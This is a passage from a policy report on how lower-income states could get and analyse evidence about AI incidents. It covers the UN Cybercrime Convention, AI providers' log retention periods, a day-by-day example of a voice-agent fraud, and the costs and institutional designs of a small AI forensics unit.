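The United Nations adopted a broader treaty in December 2024. By 29 September 2026 it had 95 signatories, including the EU, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* and the database's list of later changes. Brazil, Ghana, Namibia and South Africa are among them, as are India and Indonesia, which signed that month. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*, so nobody can yet use it to obtain evidence.

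The United States has not signed the convention, though the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime noted after the signing ceremony that the country had not ruled out doing so. Until the United States joins, the convention will not oblige it to help anyone get evidence from an American AI company. The treaty could matter sooner for getting evidence from Chinese AI companies, because China has signed it and does not belong to the Budapest Convention.

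Human rights organisations object mainly to how much evidence the treaty covers. Its list of cybercrimes is fairly short, but members must also share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning an offence for which national law allows at least four years in prison. A government that punishes criticism or homosexuality that severely could ask another member for the messages of critics or gay people. Russia proposed the treaty and originally wanted it to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* explains that the resulting text was about hacking and fraud.

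The convention's scope may still grow. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp (2026) warns that a UN meeting in January to consider a further protocol gives Russia another chance to widen it. States also disagree about the role of outside organisations at the treaty's conferences. In *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, Anjum and Abdalla (2026) are concerned about proposals to restrict references to the situation in particular countries, a rule that would make abuses hard to raise.

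Supporters reply that crime already crosses borders and that many countries lack a way to pursue it across them. The head of the UN's drugs and crime office called the convention "a vital tool to fight back together", according to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*. VOV World reports that Vietnam presents it as the first global framework of its kind and wants other countries to ratify it soon. The crimes it would help investigate include online scams, gambling and child pornography, according to *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime* (Lai, 2026). Supporters can also point to the convention's text, which says that nothing in it permits the suppression of human rights and lets a state refuse a request it believes is politically motivated.

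The right to refuse a request protects people when an independent authority holds the data, but it does little when both governments want to punish the same critic. Supporters of the UN Convention against Cybercrime are right that it is needed, since a state that has no treaty with the United States and no invitation to join the Budapest Convention has few other options. But even as a tool against crime, the UN convention will work unevenly across countries. Qatar, for example, has declared that it is not bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and sharing intimate images without consent, the articles most relevant to sexual deepfakes.

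### How long the records last

How long a company keeps data depends on the service and often on the customer's settings. The retention periods below come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Google Cloud's *Conversation history* and *Retention* by ElevenLabs, which sells tools for building voice agents.

| Service | Usual period | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, live voice and most text services for developers | Up to 30 days | Nothing for some approved customers; longer if needed to prevent harm |
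| OpenAI, speech transcription | No logs | None listed |
| Anthropic, services for developers | 30 days | Up to 2 years if software flags a breach of the rules |
| ElevenLabs, voice agents | 2 years | Customer can choose any period, including zero |
| Google Cloud, customer-service agents | 1 year | Customer can extend it to 2 years or turn logging off |

In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping logs for 30 days for its most capable models, even for most customers whose agreements had previously meant that it stored nothing, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). It made the change to detect misuse that appears only across many requests. The logs can also help investigators, but only those who act within a month, and a treaty request can take ten months.

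A preservation request can give investigators more time. OpenAI will preserve data for 90 days and extend that once, for another 90 days. Anthropic received seven such requests in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts.

### A fraud, day by day

Suppose a fraudster abroad connects an internet phone number to OpenAI's live voice service. On day 0, the voice agent calls a bank customer in a lower-middle-income country. It claims to be calling from the bank's security department and persuades the customer to approve a transfer. The customer reports the fraud on day 3.

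The police do not yet know whether an AI model was involved. They trace the number through two phone companies, and on day 20 the second company's routing records lead them to an OpenAI account. This timeline is optimistic. If the trace had taken 31 days, the conversation log would already be gone.

On day 20 the police ask OpenAI to preserve the data and also begin a treaty request. The table assumes two weeks for an order under a CLOUD Act agreement, 30 days for a voluntary answer and ten months for the treaty request:

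| Day | What happens | Conversation log if police had not asked for preservation | Conversation log if they asked on day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Police identify the account | Exists | Exists |
| 30 | OpenAI's ordinary deletion date | Gone | Exists |
| 34 | A CLOUD Act order would deliver, if the country had an agreement | Gone | Delivered |
| 50 | Voluntary answer arrives | Gone | Exists, but OpenAI probably sends only account details |
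| 110 | First preservation period ends | Gone | Exists if police renewed the request |
| 200 | Second period ends | Gone | Gone |
| 320 | Treaty answer arrives | Gone | Gone |

Account details probably survive throughout, because a company needs them for billing. They may lead to the fraudster, or only to a stolen credit card. The details would also have arrived by about day 50 under the Second Additional Protocol, had it applied to the United States. The table has no row for the UN convention because there is no date to give for it.

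The police make no mistakes but are still 120 days too late to get the conversation. They could get it if a US judge issued the warrant before day 200, or if OpenAI agreed to a further extension. OpenAI might also have kept the log for longer if its software had flagged the calls.

The customer could also bring a civil claim. OpenAI answers properly served civil requests as far as the law allows (OpenAI, 2026), but hiring a lawyer in the United States could easily cost more than the customer lost.

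If the fraudster had used a service like ElevenLabs, the service might have kept a second copy of the conversation, although a careful criminal would set the retention period to zero.

### What local law can require

A government can do much more under its own law if a local business runs the agent. If the bank's own voice agent had given the customer false instructions, the bank would know which account and model it had used. Its national regulator could require it to keep recordings, transcripts, system prompts and records of what the agent did. The bank should also record the model version for each call, as far as the provider discloses it.

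Storage would not be a serious obstacle. At ordinary telephone quality, a five-minute call takes about 2.4 megabytes. A bank with 10,000 such calls a day would need about 8.8 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard disk. The bank would also need a backup and someone to control access. The rule has to set a date for deleting the recordings, since they contain customers' private financial details.

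The necessary retention settings already exist. ElevenLabs keeps data for two years by default, which would be enough for most investigations. OpenAI keeps compliance logs for business customers for 30 days and advises customers who need them longer to download them continuously. When OpenAI stores nothing, the content stays on systems the customer controls, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). A local court can then order the customer to produce the content, if the customer has kept it.

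A preservation order is useful against any company within the country. Police could use one on the day of the complaint to preserve the bank's transfer records and the local phone company's call records. Some countries already require phone companies to keep call data for a set period, such as six months in Bosnia and twelve in Serbia. This data shows who called whom and when, but not what an AI agent said.

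A law that only requires companies to store data locally might leave investigators with fewer copies of conversations than before. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions, and India is the only lower-income country among them. To use any region outside the United States, a customer first needs approval for settings that generally keep its conversations out of OpenAI's monitoring logs. The law should therefore also require customers to keep their own copies.

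A government can require a foreign company to provide evidence as a condition of operating in its market. Since 18 August 2026, EU authorities have been able to order many online service providers to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The providers must have an office or a legal representative in the EU to receive these orders. Even the EU has had trouble putting this into practice. In March the European Commission began proceedings against 22 member states that had not reported putting the related rules fully into national law, ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports. A smaller country could also require a local representative, but an AI company might prefer to leave its market. The company would be less likely to leave if several countries imposed the requirement together.

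Governments with less bargaining power can still use public procurement to secure evidence. A ministry buying an AI service can require the company, as a condition of the contract, to keep logs for one year, give notice before changing the model and answer investigators by a set deadline. These terms cover only the services the state buys, but they need no treaty and often no new law.

On the day of the complaint, these measures can give an investigator grey-box access to agents that local organisations run. The company abroad would still hold the model's weights and training data, and none of the measures would recover the foreign fraudster's conversation log.

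## What kind of AI laboratory a lower-income state could build

A regulator who gets an AI agent's logs from a local bank still needs someone who can preserve and analyze them. In a poorer country, paying that person may leave less money for DNA tests that rape victims are already waiting for.

### Where governments stand

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for risks from advanced AI by the end of August 2026. They led the work for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, with contributors from companies that build AI, such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. They graded each country from S (the best) down to D on 22 indicators, and treated an S or A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". Three of the indicators are about incidents:

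| Indicator | What a country needs for an A | Countries with an S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record of handling a real case | About a quarter |
| Incident response | An emergency plan covering AI; arrangements for coordination, review or recovery; and an exercise or a real response | About 40% |
| Cross-border sharing | A multinational exercise involving AI, and either a sharing agreement or a joint warning or guidance | Under 30% |

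Thirteen of the countries are high-income and eight are upper-middle-income, including Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa. Only three, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, are poorer. Qiao and colleagues found these three about as well prepared overall as the upper-middle-income group, with both groups well behind the high-income countries. But the three were weaker at testing AI systems and at settling who is accountable for them.

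Three countries are too few to support a strong conclusion. In each of the assessment's six areas, the group's result depends on nine or twelve grades, so changing one grade would move it by 8 to 11 percentage points. Qiao and colleagues also chose countries partly by how much public information was available, which probably left out the least prepared countries. Kenya and Namibia are not in the sample.

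The indicators also measure plans better than ability. A country can earn an A for incident response without ever publishing an investigation. None of the 130 detailed questions behind the grades covers how many trained investigators a government has, what forensic tools they use or whether they can obtain a company's logs. Rules count only if they mention AI, so a country would get no credit for a police laboratory that is already good at copying phones and servers. Qiao and colleagues warn that a country may have arrangements they could not find.

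### Which lessons from DNA carry over

A government can copy only part of what a DNA laboratory does. DNA is stable, and the methods for reading it change slowly. Analysts can often divide a sample so the defence can have its own test done.

AI evidence is much less stable, and someone other than the investigator usually holds it. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database. In 77.1% of them, it found no evidence of the monitoring that EU law requires for high-risk systems once they are in use. The study relied largely on keywords in public reports, so the companies may have kept records that the reports did not mention. An investigator starting from the same reports would not know whether there were any records to ask for.

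AI logs are easier to share as evidence than DNA samples. Testing uses up part of a DNA sample, but investigators can make any number of exact copies of a log, so the prosecution, the defence and a laboratory abroad can each examine all of it.

Repeating the event is harder, because a model may respond differently to the same request. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, an investigator who repeats the request 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.99²⁰), and would need 299 runs for a 95% chance. A report that a laboratory "could not reproduce" a fault therefore means little unless it gives the number of runs. Even if the fault reappears, methods for explaining why it occurred have unknown error rates.

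With those differences in mind, the main lessons carry over unevenly:

| Lesson from forensic laboratories | Does it hold for AI incidents? |
|---|---|
| Document who held the evidence | Yes, and hashes make copies easy to check |
| A backlog grows whenever more cases arrive than leave | Yes, though one investigation may settle many complaints |
| Fund running costs every year, not only equipment | Yes |
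| Be able to replace essential tools | Yes, especially if a company under investigation supplies them |
| Test examiners with cases whose answers are known | Yes, and copies make such tests cheap to share |
| Store evidence now and test it later | Only if someone copies it before the company deletes it |
| Accredit methods | For copying disks and extracting logs, but not yet for explaining a model's behaviour |
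| Build a database that identifies offenders | Hardly, because many people use the same model and developers replace it |

The lessons from forensic laboratories that apply best to AI laboratories are about management, because they depend on people, money and suppliers rather than on chemistry. Lessons that rely on DNA staying the same do not apply, because AI systems can change after an incident. A state should therefore spend its first money on collecting evidence quickly.

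### Four tasks, from cheapest to dearest

Intake and evidence preservation cost the least. One trained person can take complaints, record the time, product and account involved, save screenshots and files with their hashes, and ask the company that same day to preserve its logs. Users, journalists, researchers and other outsiders revealed 95% of the incidents in Mumtaz and colleagues' study. The share is probably lower for incidents in general, because public databases often miss problems that companies find and fix themselves. But companies also rely on people to notice failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

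A legal duty on companies to report incidents would help, but the state would still need a complaints line, because users could complain on the first day. The EU's AI Act generally gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, but 10 days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If a company took 15 days to report and deleted its logs after 30, investigators would have about two weeks left to obtain them.

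A lower-income state probably does not need to build its own public incident database. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* argues that existing databases, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's, suit public accountability better than government use because their scope and reliability are limited. It recommends that the US Congress create a government system. A lower-income state could keep confidential case files, adapt the reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose, and send public summaries to the existing databases.

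Log analysis is the next cheapest task. Much of it is ordinary digital forensics, and a small case needs little more than a computer and a patient examiner. Large cases are expensive because they contain more logs than people can read. METR and Redwood's inquiry used about $400,000 of credits on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that rate, a case with 20 transcripts would cost about $6,000. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, could do some of this work on the laboratory's own machines, which would keep the victim's data away from a company that might be at fault. Examiners would need to test any such tool on logs they already understand, since Wijk and colleagues found the AI agents they used unreliable even with excellent access.

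Testing a model means running it again, often hundreds of times. At $1 per run, the 299 runs in the earlier example would cost about $300. If each run is a long agent task costing $20, the total would be about $6,000. Finding a fault that appears once in a thousand runs would take nearly 3,000 runs, or about $60,000 at $20 each. The provider may also have withdrawn the version involved, though the laboratory can keep its own copy if the model is open-weight.

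The most expensive task is examining a model's internals, which requires the model's weights, powerful chips and rare specialists. Renting a server with eight AI chips for a year would cost $219,000, assuming a rate of $25 an hour. For most commercial models this money would be wasted, because the provider does not release the weights. A lower-income state should leave this work to a university or a foreign partner until a case requires it.

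### What five people would cost

Namibia's DNA division has an operating budget of around N$3.5 million, according to the newspaper *The Namibian*. That is about $206,000 at 17 Namibian dollars to the US dollar, the rate the South African rand briefly reached on 17 November (Diarra 2026, *Rand Briefly Hits 17 per Dollar*). The $400,000 of credits used in one AI inquiry would cover that budget for almost two years.

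The comparison looks worse because the division's budget is unusually low. Kambowe's *Pittance for DNA testing* reports that it was already N$3.5 million in 2020, when the institute needed about N$20.9 million for DNA tests. The budget also probably leaves out salaries. Parliament of Namibia's *Vote 39 Home Affairs* (2025) puts the whole forensic science programme at N$57.9 million, or about $3.4 million.

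Suppose a country with similar wages hires an AI engineer at $50,000 a year, a legally trained head at $40,000, two digital examiners at $30,000 each and an evidence officer at $20,000. These salaries and the other costs below are assumptions, and a government would need to replace them with local figures.

| Item | Assumption | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $170,000 a year | $850,000 |
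| Computers, storage and a secure room | $120,000 at the start, $60,000 in year four | $180,000 |
| Forensic software | $40,000 a year | $200,000 |
| AI model fees and rented chips | $40,000 a year | $200,000 |
| Training and travel | $25,000 a year | $125,000 |
| Proficiency tests and accreditation | $15,000 a year | $75,000 |
| Rent, power and other costs | $20,000 a year | $100,000 |
| Reserve | 15% of the above | $259,500 |
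| **Total** | | **$1,989,500** |

The unit would cost about $400,000 a year, or 12% of what Namibia budgets for forensic science. METR and Redwood used credits worth about the same amount in six days. At their inquiry's cost per transcript, the unit's $40,000 a year for AI fees and chips would cover about 130 transcripts, so it could not attempt a case of that size without help. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough to run more than 35 such units for five years.

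The assumptions about salaries and exchange rates are especially fragile. An AI engineer might leave for a company, and doubling one engineer's salary to prevent this would add about $290,000 over five years, including the reserve. About 45% of the spending before the reserve would probably go to foreign suppliers, so a weaker currency would raise costs. The Rio Times' *Rand Falls 6% in a Month After Local Vote* (2026) reports that the rand lost about 6% against the dollar between 4 November and early December. A lasting fall of that size would add roughly N$850,000 to the five-year cost.

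The unit would also handle fairly few cases. If the engineer and two examiners each work 220 days a year, they have 660 days in total. Training, testing their methods and appearing in court might take 30% of that, and they should leave a fifth of the rest free to keep the queue short. At ten working days per case, they could finish about 37 cases a year for nearly $11,000 each, compared with about $250 a case to clear Namibia's DNA backlog.

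The best argument against building the unit is that the money could clear Namibia's DNA backlog instead. The unit would cost about N$33.8 million over five years, more than the N$30 million the Namibian police say they need to clear 7,000 waiting DNA cases. Many of those cases involve rape or murder, and nobody knows how many serious AI incidents Namibia has. A government that could fund only one should probably choose the DNA tests, although a single payment would not stop the backlog from returning.

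Starting smaller would avoid much of the conflict. An evidence officer and one examiner, working in an existing laboratory, would cost $50,000 a year in salaries. With $15,000 for software, $8,000 for training, $6,000 for equipment, $5,000 for AI fees and the same 15% reserve, the total would be about $97,000 a year, or $483,000 over five years. The two staff could handle intake, preservation and simple log analysis. After a year or two, the government could tell from their records whether the country had enough cases to justify hiring the other three.

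### Where the investigators could work

The five people could join an existing agency or a new institution. In the largest model, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The administration requested $145 million and 445 full-time staff for it in the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025). That is about $326,000 per post, nearly as much as a lower-income state would spend on the whole five-person unit in a year. The other costs in this table are rough estimates based on the unit's budget:

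| Design | Staff | Powers | Independence | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory network | Three teams of five | Those of the agencies that run the laboratories | Depends on those agencies | $1.2 million |
| Accident investigation board | Five investigators, plus board members and lawyers | Its own, to compel records and testimony | Strongest, if separate from regulators and police | More than $400,000 |
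| Unit in a cyber emergency team or police laboratory | Two to five | Police can seek warrants; emergency teams often rely on cooperation | Weakest when its own parent agency used the AI system | $97,000 to $400,000 |
| Regional laboratory | Ten, shared by eight states | Each state's own, used on its behalf | Strong against any one member | $800,000, or $100,000 per state |
| Standing international team | A core of ten, with experts on call | Only what the requesting state can grant | Strong against that state, weaker against donors | At least $800,000, probably from donors |

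The Foundation for American Innovation's *Could a National AI Forensics Lab Help Address AI Chip Smuggling?* (2022) proposes a network of laboratories for the United States, modelled on nuclear forensics. After thieves took nuclear material from the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, an informal group of scientists developed ways to investigate such material. The foundation suggests that AI laboratories with complementary skills could cooperate in the same way. They might learn to analyze incidents, identify a model from its outputs, or identify a chip from a random sample.

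The proposal is only a sketch, aimed mainly at smuggling, and gives no budget. A country that can barely staff one laboratory could not run several. But the nuclear scientists began as an informal group, and a poorer state could join a similar group by paying for a few flights and some staff time. Research on identifying which AI model wrote a text would be especially useful to police who have a fraudulent message and do not know which company to approach.

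Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI prefer an agency like the NTSB. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) describes their proposal for a US federal body that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and hire outside experts. To reassure companies, it would open investigations only after defined triggers, limit each investigation to the incident and protect some confidential information. One agency would take priority so that companies would not face several investigations at once.

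*Beyond Training* (2026) supports the aviation model for a different reason. It argues that unless a separate body investigates, operators tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them. It also draws on the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who wants to separate reporting from liability. That separation, like GovAI's safe harbours, could leave victims without evidence. American law partly addresses this problem by barring the NTSB's conclusions from damages suits while letting courts use its investigators' factual findings.

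A foreign AI company could ignore orders from a small state's board, but the board could still enforce its orders against the local bank, hospital or ministry that deployed the system. These powers are worth having, but a government can give them to investigators in an existing agency without paying for a board. A poor state needs a clear mandate more than a separate body, although *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that several researchers want a single outside body with a clear mandate for audits or incident response.

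The cheapest design puts the unit inside a national cyber emergency team or a police digital laboratory. Cyber teams already take urgent reports, and police examiners already copy disks and testify. Governments may well be moving this way, since Qiao and colleagues searched the websites of national cyber emergency teams, among other places, for incident channels and emergency plans. The work needs both the cyber team's speed and the police laboratory's custody rules, so whichever agency hosts the unit should have a written agreement with the other.

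The obvious weakness of a police unit is its lack of independence. If police arrest the wrong person because of face recognition software, a police unit should not be the only one to investigate. A law could require the unit to hand such cases, with copies of the evidence, to an ombudsman or a neighbouring country's investigators. This would not stop a government determined to hide a failure, but neither would a new board appointed by the same government.

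A regional laboratory would spread the cost of an AI engineer and rare language skills over several countries. It would also give companies one office to deal with, and eight states could bargain for access better than one. Members might stop paying, but they could reduce that risk by paying a year in advance. They might also refuse to let citizens' private conversations leave the country. To address this, each state could keep the originals and have its own staff handle intake, while the regional examiners worked on copies or travelled to the evidence. The host government should have no say over which cases the laboratory takes.

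An international team could be the fastest source of help for a country with no AI investigators of its own. WITNESS already helps this way with analyzing suspected deepfakes, and the International Commission on Missing Persons did so with identifying the dead from the 1990s wars in the former Yugoslavia. A standing team could adapt METR's July 2026 proposal for outside investigations, which covers the access investigators might need and how to share their findings.

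The main advantage of such a team is experience, because it might see ten serious incidents a year when each country sees one. But it could leave a country no more capable than before, a donor could withdraw its money, and the team would have no automatic right to the developer's records. To limit its dependence on the team, the country could have at least one local examiner work on every case and keep a full copy of the evidence, the team's notes and the software settings.

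For most lower-income states, the best first step is to place two people in an existing laboratory and give them the legal power to obtain evidence from local deployers. A regional laboratory would be a sensible second step once several countries have people who can send it well-preserved evidence. A full accident board makes more sense for a country with its own AI developers, such as India or Brazil, because the board's orders would bind them.

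### What international networks offer

Kenya has a head start in testing models. In 2024 it was the only country outside the high-income group to help found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government bodies that evaluate AI. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Qiao and colleagues note that its members tested AI agents together in 2025, and in February 2026 the network published areas of agreement on automated evaluations.

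Membership in the network gives Kenya contact with professional model testers and a say in their methods, which would help with the third task, testing a model after an incident. But the network was not set up to investigate incidents or obtain evidence, and membership does not oblige an AI company to give Kenya its logs. Kenya's police digital unit would also need to work with the officials who take part in the network, or what those officials learn may never be used in a criminal case.

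The UN's recent work on AI offers less direct help with building a laboratory. In 2024 the General Assembly called for more cooperation on building AI capacity. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI issued a preliminary report, and governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These efforts could lead to training and shared tools, but none gives a state an investigator or a right to evidence. Also in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. Its purposes include safe and fair AI, but it is too new to judge.

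Qiao and colleagues suggest more practical help: free or cheap tools, materials in local languages, regional training, long-term technical support and named contacts for cross-border emergencies. They would judge the help partly by whether people use, maintain and update the tools. That is a better measure than the number of officials trained, from which American auditors learned little in Mexico.

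They also recommend joint exercises, citing one that the World Health Organization ran in April 2026 to test how countries share information and move staff in a health emergency. An AI version could begin with a made-up complaint. Each country would have to find the local deployer, preserve the logs and reach the right person at the AI company, while the organisers recorded how many days that took and which logs had expired by then.
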